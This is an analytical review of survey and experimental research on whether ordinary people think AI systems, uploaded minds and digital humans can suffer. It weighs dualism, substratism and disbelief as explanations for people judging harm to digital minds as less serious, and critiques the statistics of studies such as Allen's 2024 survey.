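Mark Phelan and Wesley Buckwalter think that people's judgements depend mainly on function. In *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!*, Phelan claims that ordinary people tacitly understand mental states by their causes and effects, as functionalist philosophers do. On this view, people deny feelings to robots and companies because the ones researchers have described don't seem to perform the functions of feelings. Phelan reports that people willingly attribute feelings to robots when the description includes those functions.

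In his most striking example, participants were no less willing to attribute happiness and anger to a ghost than to a comparable living man, as long as these states had their usual causes and effects. If people thought that feelings required a biological body, participants should have been less willing to attribute them to the ghost.

Knobe and Prinz found a similar result with a chair. In their story, a sorceress gave the chair a mind, so that it could think, plan, make requests and complain when people got them wrong. Participants rated whether the chair could feel happy or sad at an average of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for a company. Wood is no more like flesh than silicon is, so people don't seem to have a general rule that only flesh can have feelings.

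But these are also the stories a dualist would accept most easily. A ghost is a mind without a body, and the chair has a mind because a sorceress put one there. Someone who believes in souls can attribute anger to a ghost without thinking that anger is a matter of causes and effects. Even a firm physicalist can go along with a ghost story and say that Hamlet's father wants revenge. A computer has no soul or magic to explain its feelings, so the results count against the idea that people always require a biological body for feeling, but they don't show that people would accept feelings in a computer.

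Eric Thomson, a commenter on Phelan's article, raised a different objection, that people may use causes and effects as evidence of a feeling without thinking that the feeling consists of them. His example is a grandmother who knows from how it feels that her stomach hurts. She might infer from her grandson's groans that he is in pain, and still doubt that a robot's groans were a sign of pain.

Reuter finds some consensus among researchers that physical make-up is central to whether people attribute conscious states, which puts Phelan and Buckwalter in the minority. The experiments are compatible with a weaker view than either side's. On this view, people rely heavily on what a being is made of when they know little else about it, but a good enough story can override that clue.

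### What people expect of AI

The robot experiments mostly date from around 2010, when few participants could have held a conversation with a machine. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. By subjective experience they meant that a being has its own point of view from which it experiences things. They counted perceptions such as sight as well as feelings such as pleasure and pain.

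Some respondents estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. All were also asked how likely it was that none would ever exist. The medians, with half of the answers above and half below, were as follows:

| | In 2024 | By 2034 | By 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| US public | 5% | 30% | 60% | 25% |

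These figures are the probabilities that respondents gave, so the 60 per cent for 2100 isn't the share of Americans who expect conscious machines by then. The public's answers for 2100 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so many people must have answered close to one end or the other. In both groups, respondents who instead named the year by which the probability would reach 50 per cent gave a median of 2050. They couldn't answer "never", which may have made their forecasts earlier.

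The estimates are the most direct evidence that many lay people accept some form of substrate independence. The Princeton survey's questions about physical substrates did not settle whether they do. Someone who gives a machine a 60 per cent chance of having experiences can't also be certain that experience requires living tissue. But someone who answers "never" may still think such a machine is possible and simply expect that nobody will manage, or be allowed, to build it.

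These answers are hard to compare with those about Jimmy because Dreksler and colleagues group perceiving with feeling, as philosophers do, whereas lay people said that Jimmy could see but not that it could feel pain. A respondent who expects future AI systems to have something like vision could give a high probability while still thinking that no machine will ever suffer. To learn how many people expect AI systems that can be harmed, researchers would need to ask about pain and pleasure separately from perception.

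The public also linked ability to experience more closely than the researchers did. A majority of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to perform as well as a human therapist, judge or author of complex books. There was no task on the list for which most AI researchers thought so. If AI systems come to do these jobs well, people who hold this view will have to give it up or conclude that the systems have experiences. The survey measured opinion in 2024, and people who have since seen a machine do such work may already have changed their minds in one of these ways.

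Neither group was confident that people would be able to recognise an AI system with subjective experience if someone built one. The median estimate in both groups was a 60 per cent chance.

### Copying a person into a computer

*Mind uploading* is the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer, usually by scanning the brain in full detail. Anyone who believes a person could survive this must accept portability as well as substrate independence.

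In research published in 2018, the psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues asked people to judge a scientist who transfers his own mind to a computer. People who were more prone to sexual disgust, or who cared more about purity as a moral value, condemned him more strongly. People who were more familiar with science fiction or more anxious about death were more approving. In 2021 the researchers reported that people with more Machiavellian personalities, who are more willing to manipulate others, also approved more of transferring a mind to a computer.

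Whether people approve of uploading doesn't show whether they think it would work. Someone who condemns the scientist may think he has killed himself and left a program behind, or may think he has succeeded and find life without a body repellent. The link with disgust and purity fits the second attitude slightly better. In the 2018 research, people who condemned suicide were also more accepting of uploading, which would be odd if they thought the scientist had ended his life. This evidence is indirect, and a direct test would be to ask people whether the man in the computer is the same person as the scientist.

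Research on physical copies suggests that many people would doubt that a mind could exist in a computer. Justin Sytsma and Melissa Snater asked participants to imagine that scientists had scanned them and built an exact physical duplicate, including the brain. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.25 that the duplicate would feel pain when injured and 3.98 that it would dream when asleep. Reuter considers this fairly strong support for intuitive dualism, though he notes that the study lacked a comparison with bodily traits. Without one, some of the hesitation could reflect doubts about the copying. People who are this unsure about a biological copy will probably be even less sure about a copy in a computer.

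Belief in a soul could make people either more or less willing to accept that a mind could exist in a computer. In the duplicate study's scenario, scientists could not copy any non-physical part of a person, such as a soul. A believer who accepts this should expect an uploaded mind to lack what made it a person, so uploading should seem less possible to her than to a programmer who thinks of his mind as software. But she already believes that a mind can leave its body. If she pictures uploading as moving a soul rather than copying a brain, a mind in a computer may seem no stranger to her than one in the enchanted chair.

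Believing that the mind is physical doesn't necessarily mean believing that it could be uploaded to a computer. In a 2021 study by Rodrigo Díaz, 81 per cent of participants agreed that neural activity fully explained feelings of pain, but someone could agree with that and still think that only nerve cells can produce them.

A single question about whether a mind could be uploaded to a computer would group together people who disagree about nearly everything else. Researchers could learn more by first measuring belief in a soul, then asking separately whether the computer would feel anything and whether the person had survived. Someone who believes in souls might say that the computer would feel but the person had not survived, if she thinks that God could give the machine a new soul but that the old one has gone elsewhere.

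## Is harm to a digital mind judged less serious, and does belief in separation matter?

In a 2024 survey, Americans rated harming a digital human as less than half as bad as harming an ordinary person, although they had just read that the two suffer in exactly the same way. Doubt that a digital human could suffer accounts for about half of the gap between digital humans and chimpanzees, and possibly for much more. Nobody knows whether dualism contributes to that doubt. A search found no study that measured people's beliefs about mind and body and then asked the same people about harm to digital minds.

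### An assumption many people rejected

Carter Allen posted the survey online in July 2024. Allen's team recruited 400 Americans through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and matched them to the national population in age, gender and political orientation. Three gave incomplete answers.

Participants imagined a future in which computers can simulate people in exact detail, including their bodies, brains and mental activity. They read that the simulated brains would have the same mechanisms and functions as biological ones, and that digital humans would "therefore" have exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure. They then used sliders to rate digital humans and chimpanzees on their capacity for suffering, their intelligence and how bad it would be to harm them, with 100 meaning the same as for a typical human.

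| | Chimpanzee | Digital human |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 53.7 |
| Intelligence | 57.2 | 76.6 |
| Badness of harm | 83.9 | 44.4 |

Every participant rated both beings, but each column gives the average for only the half who later discussed that being with a chatbot.

Anyone who accepted the description should have rated the digital human's capacity to suffer at 100, but participants marked it down by 46 points. Allen's team had also described chimpanzees as suffering just as humans do, and participants marked them down by only 13 points, so most of the disbelief was specific to digital humans. Participants also marked down the digital human's intelligence, but only by 23 points, half as much as its capacity to suffer. This fits the earlier finding that people attribute thought to machines more readily than they attribute pain.

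Although the average rating was 53.7, some people probably accepted the description and others rejected it almost completely. The ratings had a standard deviation of 36.5, whereas ratings spread evenly along the slider would have one of about 29, so many people must have answered near one end or the other.

They could disagree about the inference marked by "therefore". A functionalist would accept that a system with all the mechanisms of a brain also has its feelings. Someone who holds Saad's biological requirement could agree that the simulation is perfect and still deny that it feels anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. A dualist who thinks feeling belongs to the soul could reject the same inference. The low rating doesn't show which of these views the respondents held.

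This is a problem for thought experiments in which people are asked to suppose that a machine suffers as they do, and then whether hurting it is just as bad. People who don't keep to the supposition are judging a machine that they think feels little or nothing, so their answers don't show whether the material matters to them, though they can look like substratism. Allen's team could detect this problem because they asked about suffering as well as harm, but asking about suffering doesn't make people accept the supposition.

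People accept some unlikely suppositions. Most readers of Knobe and Prinz's story seem to have accepted that a sorceress had given a chair a mind. This may be partly because magic needs no mechanism, so readers have no step in the reasoning to dispute.

Later experiments suggest that the doubt extends to other kinds of machine. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, Ladak and Caviola report five preregistered experiments with 3,455 participants. Participants imagined interacting with future AI systems that were indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and functionality. On average, they still attributed very low levels of consciousness to these systems. Allen's participants were less sceptical, perhaps because they had read that digital humans would have feelings, or because a copy of a human brain seems more likely to be conscious than an AI system that only works like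 a person.

### Disbelief or substratism?

Allen's team concluded that people care less about digital humans mainly because they doubt such beings could be sentient, not because of pure substratism. They considered this good news because a factual doubt might fade as digital minds become more plausible, whereas speciesism has been hard to change.

The evidence was a regression, a statistical model that used each person's ratings of a being's intelligence and capacity to suffer to predict how bad they would rate harming it. The model adjusted for which being was rated and whether the person had talked to the chatbot yet. Each extra point for capacity to suffer predicted a harm rating 0.65 points higher, and each extra point for intelligence predicted one 0.12 points higher.

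These weights allow a rough calculation, which is this report's own. Digital humans scored 33.6 points lower than chimpanzees for suffering and 19.4 points higher for intelligence, so the expected gap in harm is:

*0.65 × 33.6 − 0.12 × 19.4 ≈ 19.5 points*

The actual gap was 39.5 points, so the two ratings account for about half of it.

Chimpanzees are an awkward standard, because people may discount harm to them for reasons of species. The same weights can also be used to compare each being with an ordinary human, who scores 100 on every slider by definition:

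| | Chimpanzee | Digital human |
|---|---|---|
| Points below a human for badness of harm | 16.1 | 55.6 |
| Explained by rating of suffering | 8.3 | 30.1 |
| Explained by rating of intelligence | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Unexplained | 2.7 | 22.7 |

The ratings explain nearly all of the chimpanzee's shortfall, but they leave almost 23 points of the digital human's shortfall unexplained. Substratism could explain those points, but so could several other things.

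One of them is imprecise measurement. A single slider measures beliefs about suffering only crudely, which usually makes a regression weight too small. If people think that harm matters in exact proportion to the capacity to suffer, the true weight is 1, and doubt about suffering explains 33.6 of the 39.5 points between the two beings, or 85 per cent. The team's conclusion is therefore reasonable, but their weights support only a weaker version of it.

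Participants could also have had reasons other than prejudice to discount the harm. Someone who thinks that a digital human suffers, but that a technician could restore it from a backup, may see the harm as less permanent. Others may care less about a being that doesn't exist yet.

On the other hand, some substratism may be hidden in the suffering ratings. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, points out that policymakers, developers and consumers would have an incentive not to acknowledge sentience in AI if doing so were expensive. This resembles Mazor's suspicion about Descartes and animals. If some participants first decided that a computer program doesn't deserve protection, and gave it a low rating for capacity to suffer for that reason, their prejudice would appear in the calculation as disbelief that the program can suffer.

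Allen's team has made its data public, so researchers could learn more without recruiting anyone, by looking only at the people who rated the digital human's capacity to suffer at or near 100. If those people also rated harm near 100, there would be little substratism left to explain. If their average for harm was closer to 70, something other than disbelief that the digital human can suffer must be lowering it.

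### Four rounds with a chatbot

After the first ratings, Allen's team randomly assigned participants to discuss either chimpanzees or digital humans with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to argue that harming one would be as bad as harming a typical human. In each of four rounds, participants read a passage from the model and replied with questions or objections. They then saw their original ratings and could change them.

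The average rating for harming a digital human rose from 44.4 to 56.9 among people who had discussed digital humans (*d* = 0.59). The equivalent rating for chimpanzees rose from 83.9 to 87.6 (*d* = 0.36). Allen's team wondered whether people might be more open-minded about digital beings than about animals, but noted that chimpanzee ratings had less room to rise. That seems enough to explain the difference, because the chimpanzee ratings rose by 23 per cent of the distance left to 100 and the digital human ratings by 22 per cent.

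The rating of the digital human's capacity to suffer also rose, from 53.7 to 63.7, and the rating of its intelligence rose by 3.7 points. With the same regression weights, these changes would predict a rise of about 6.9 points in the harm rating, a little over half of the 12.5 points observed.

The team's own analysis of this question produced a very different result. They estimated how much of the conversation's effect on harm ratings was due to changes in ratings of suffering. The published estimate is 0.60 points for digital humans (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 1.25), compared with 5.92 for chimpanzees (3.40 to 8.50). If those figures are right, changed views about suffering contributed almost nothing to people's greater concern for digital humans, which would be strong evidence against the team's conclusion.

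However, the team may have swapped the two estimates by mistake. An effect that works through beliefs about suffering can't be much more certain than the change in those beliefs. The conversation about chimpanzees barely changed beliefs about their suffering (*p* = 0.032), yet the interval for chimpanzees lies far from zero. The estimate for chimpanzees, 5.92, is also larger than the entire 3.7-point rise in concern for them. The conversation about digital humans changed beliefs about suffering much more clearly (*p* < 0.001), but the interval for digital humans only just excludes zero. If the estimates were swapped, beliefs about suffering account for nearly half of the rise in concern for digital humans, in line with the other calculations. The public data should show whether they were.

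Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They had just heard four rounds of argument for one conclusion, and were then invited to change their ratings if their views had changed. Allen's team compared each group with the group that had discussed the other being. This controls for the effect of answering the same question twice, but not for a wish to please, because only one group had heard the chatbot argue for higher ratings for digital humans. The team acknowledged that a wish to please might explain some or much of the effect, and planned to question the same people again about a month later.

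People who thought the chatbot had been more respectful also raised their harm ratings more. They may have listened more carefully to a chatbot they found polite, or agreed with it out of politeness. No group talked to a chatbot that argued the opposite case, so the study can't show whether people became more concerned because the arguments were good or because people tend to shift towards any view they have just heard argued.

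### People who care about AIs

Allen's survey didn't ask participants what else they believed. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, looked for traits and beliefs that are associated with moral concern for AIs. They surveyed 300 Americans on Prolific and analysed the answers of the 283 who passed an attention check. Participants read that "artificial beings" include robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving computer programs, so one participant may have pictured a robotic vacuum cleaner and another a digital human.

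Substratism and techno-animism were among the strongest predictors. Animism is the belief that nonhuman things have a soul, a life force or some degree of personhood, and *techno-animism* extends this to technology. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with six statements about substratism, such as "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", and three about techno-animism, such as "The boundaries between humanity, nature, and technology are vague and interchangeable".

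The table gives standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations the outcome changes when the belief increases by one standard deviation. They adjust for demographic differences and some of the other predictors.

| Outcome | Substratism | Techno-animism |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing thoughts and feelings to future AIs | −0.30 | 0.28 |
| Excluding AIs from moral concern | 0.48 | −0.38 |
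| Breadth of moral concern for all beings | −0.18 | 0.02 |

In the original units, each extra point on the substratism scale was associated with rating the minds of future AIs 4.9 points lower out of 100, and with scoring 0.56 points higher out of 7 on excluding AIs from moral concern. Each extra point of techno-animism was associated with a mind rating 4.6 points higher and an exclusion score 0.44 points lower. The last row is less relevant here because it covers 12 kinds of being, from family members to apple trees, only two of which were artificial. Its result for substratism was also no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

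Substratism and exclusion are linked partly because the questions used to measure them overlap. Someone who agrees that artificial beings always count for less is unlikely to agree that "considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too", which is one of the statements in the exclusion measure. The substratism statement also doesn't distinguish prejudice from disbelief. Someone who thinks that no artificial being can feel anything has a good reason to say that they all count for less, whatever they are made of.

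The first row of the table suggests that this happened. A pure substratist has no reason to attribute less mind to a machine, but people who scored higher on substratism did attribute less mind to future AIs. Either the scale picks up doubts about sentience, or people prejudiced against machines also deny that machines have minds.

Another pair of questions gives some support to the role of disbelief. On average, participants rated the claim that artificial beings' feelings are worth the same as human feelings at 1.92 out of 7 for beings that existed in 2021 and 3.15 for future ones. Most people presumably expect future machines to be non-biological too, so a dislike of the material wouldn't explain the increase. They more likely expect future machines to have more feelings. But 3.15 is still below the midpoint, and the questions don't show how much of the remaining reluctance is due to disbelief.

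Techno-animism is not good evidence that belief in spirits makes people kinder to machines. The published statement doesn't mention spirits, and a programmer who thinks of his mind as software could easily agree that the boundary between humanity and technology is vague. Pauketat and Anthis also tested the statement "Human beings contain a spirit", but left it out of the scale because it fitted poorly with the other three. A measure of the scale's internal consistency was 0.68 with that statement and 0.77 without it. By a rough calculation, this implies that belief in a human spirit correlated at only about 0.2 with the rest of the scale.

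That discarded statement is the closest any of these studies came to measuring dualism alongside attitudes to AIs. The data are public, so anyone could check whether people who agreed with the statement were more likely to exclude AIs from moral concern.

The study did report results for religion, which is a poor substitute for a measure of dualism. If many believers thought that God gives souls only to humans, as in the objection Turing considered, religious participants should have attributed less mind to machines. But they differed from non-religious participants by less than one point out of 100 when rating future AIs, and by 0.1 points out of 7 on exclusion. Chance could easily explain both differences. The true gap in ratings of future AIs could be about six points, but that would still be small compared with the differences associated with substratism.

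### Does a human-like body matter?

Telling people that a machine has feelings didn't persuade many of Allen's participants. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, avoided the problem by describing only how AIs look and act. They showed 13 pairs of artificial beings to each of 1,163 Americans on Prolific, who chose which being in each pair would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions covered seven of 11 features, such as cooperation, intelligence and physical appearance, and the researchers varied the level of each feature at random. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

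Participants were 15.9 percentage points more likely to choose a being if it had a human-like body, and 6.6 points more likely if it had a robot-like body, than if it had no body. The 9.3-point difference suggests that participants cared about human likeness as well as about whether there was a physical thing to damage. But participants weren't told whether the human-like body was made of flesh or plastic, so the result doesn't show how much the material matters.

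Some kinds of behaviour mattered more than the body. A being that expressed emotions to a great extent scored 22.1 points higher than one that expressed none. Acting on moral judgements added 23.7 points, recognising emotions 18.4, and cooperating with humans 17.6. Trying to avoid damage, perhaps the most obvious sign that something can be hurt, added only 12.2.

This order is hard to explain by doubt about sentience alone, since a being can suffer without being moral or cooperative. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a threat and so care about them only if they seem well-intentioned. Alternatively, people may treat moral behaviour as a sign of feeling, perhaps because they assume that a being can care about right and wrong only if it has felt something.

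The researchers thought the effect of a human-like body was more likely to come from a bias towards human-looking things than from the body suggesting a mind, because the descriptions also included more direct signs of a mind. But each participant saw only seven of the features. Emotional expression was missing from about 40 per cent of the sets that included the body, so the body may often have been one of the few clues to a mind. Even when a description mentioned emotions, a human face could have made them seem more real. It therefore remains plausible that the body mattered because it suggested a mind.

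The experiment also doesn't measure how wrong people think it is to harm an AI, because participants had to choose one of the two beings. Someone who thinks that neither can be wronged would still have picked one, perhaps the one that seemed more human. When the researchers asked 20 new participants to explain their choices, nearly half mentioned features that made the being seem more human. Most took "harm" to include both physical and psychological damage, which makes it less likely that bodies mattered only because people could picture kicking a robot but not harming a program.

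A digital human has only a simulated body. If people treat that as no body, they would not feel whatever concern a human appearance produces, though the digital human could still express emotions and behave morally. Allen's participants read a description of the simulation but did not see a face or hear a voice. A video call with a digital human might change their ratings more than an argument about whether it can suffer.

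### Is concern for digital minds growing?

The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, has surveyed Americans about AI since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) reported results for 3,500 people from one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. In 2021, moral concern for AIs was higher than the researchers had expected, and it increased significantly by 2023.

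Respondents showed more concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for any other kind of AI in the survey. This is consistent with Allen's results, because people can care more about a copied brain than about a chatbot and still care much less about it than about a chimpanzee.

The 2024 wave is the latest with published results. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared 1,099 people from survey panels that closely matched the census with 1,510 people from Prolific. In the panel sample, 17 per cent believed that sentient AIs already existed, 45 per cent said they did not, and 38 per cent were unsure. When asked whether sentient AIs are possible, 35 per cent said yes, 25 per cent said no and 40 per cent were unsure. Because so many people are undecided, opinions could still shift a long way in either direction.

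The general public also expects sentient AI within about two to five years, much sooner than the Americans surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues did. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference. AIMS asked people to guess how many years it would take, so those who thought it would never happen had no obvious number to give.

Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024. The rise could reflect concern for the machines, since a ban would prevent them from suffering, or fear of them. Support for a ban is therefore a poor measure of how seriously people take harm to digital minds.

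The comparison of samples matters for the other studies in this section because Allen's survey, the study of techno-animism, the conjoint experiment and the research on scepticism all recruited people through Prolific. Prolific users showed less moral concern for AIs than the panel sample did, and attributed less mind to them, by about five points. The demographic differences that Pauketat and colleagues analysed accounted for only 4 per cent of the gap in moral concern, so researchers can't easily correct for that gap. If Allen's participants were unusual in the same way, the average American would rate harm to a digital human somewhat higher than 44.4.

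People on Prolific were less concerned than the panel sample, even though more of them said that sentient AIs are possible (41 per cent, compared with 35 per cent). The two samples differ in many ways, and fewer people on Prolific thought that sentient AIs already existed, which may explain their lower concern. Someone can accept substrate independence in principle and still see no reason to worry about existing machines.

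*2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran another wave in 2025 and is studying substratism. That research might help distinguish prejudice from disbelief if it measures people's attitudes towards a machine that they believe suffers.

### Would a dualist care less?

There is no direct test of the rival predictions, so the best evidence comes from people's ratings of suffering. Allen's results fit the prediction that people who accept substrate independence will take harm to a digital human seriously. Participants who rated digital humans as more capable of suffering also rated harm to them as worse, and arguments for digital humans' moral status increased both ratings.

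But this supports only the last step in the reasoning, from believing that a being can suffer to judging that harming it is bad. It doesn't show why people believed a digital human could suffer, since the programmer and a dualist who thinks machines could receive souls might both give high ratings.

The opposite prediction, that dualists will be indifferent to machines because machines have no souls, has no support so far. Religious people didn't attribute noticeably less mind to future AIs, and the panel sample in AIMS was more religious and more concerned about AIs than the Prolific sample. Both findings are weak evidence, because neither study measured dualism and a person can be religious without believing the mind is separate from the body. The findings are consistent with Turing's reply to the theological objection, but also with the possibility that most people never think about souls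 when they answer questions about AI.

Researchers could test this directly by first asking participants whether people have a non-physical soul, whether a machine could have one, and whether a machine could have feelings without one. A week or two later, the participants could rate a digital human's capacity to suffer and how bad it would be to harm it. If dualism leads to indifference only because dualists think machines have no souls, dualists who think a machine could have one should be as concerned as anyone else. If they were still less concerned than physicalists who gave the same ratings for suffering, dualism would have to affect their judgement in some other way.

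Such a study would also need to distinguish between kinds of harm. Caviola says research is still needed on how intuitive beliefs about minds apply to AIs that people can copy, delete or restore. Allen's survey used a single slider for "harming" a digital human. A participant might think that torturing a digital human would be as bad as torturing a person, but that deleting one of two identical copies would harm nobody. They would have had to combine both opinions into one number.
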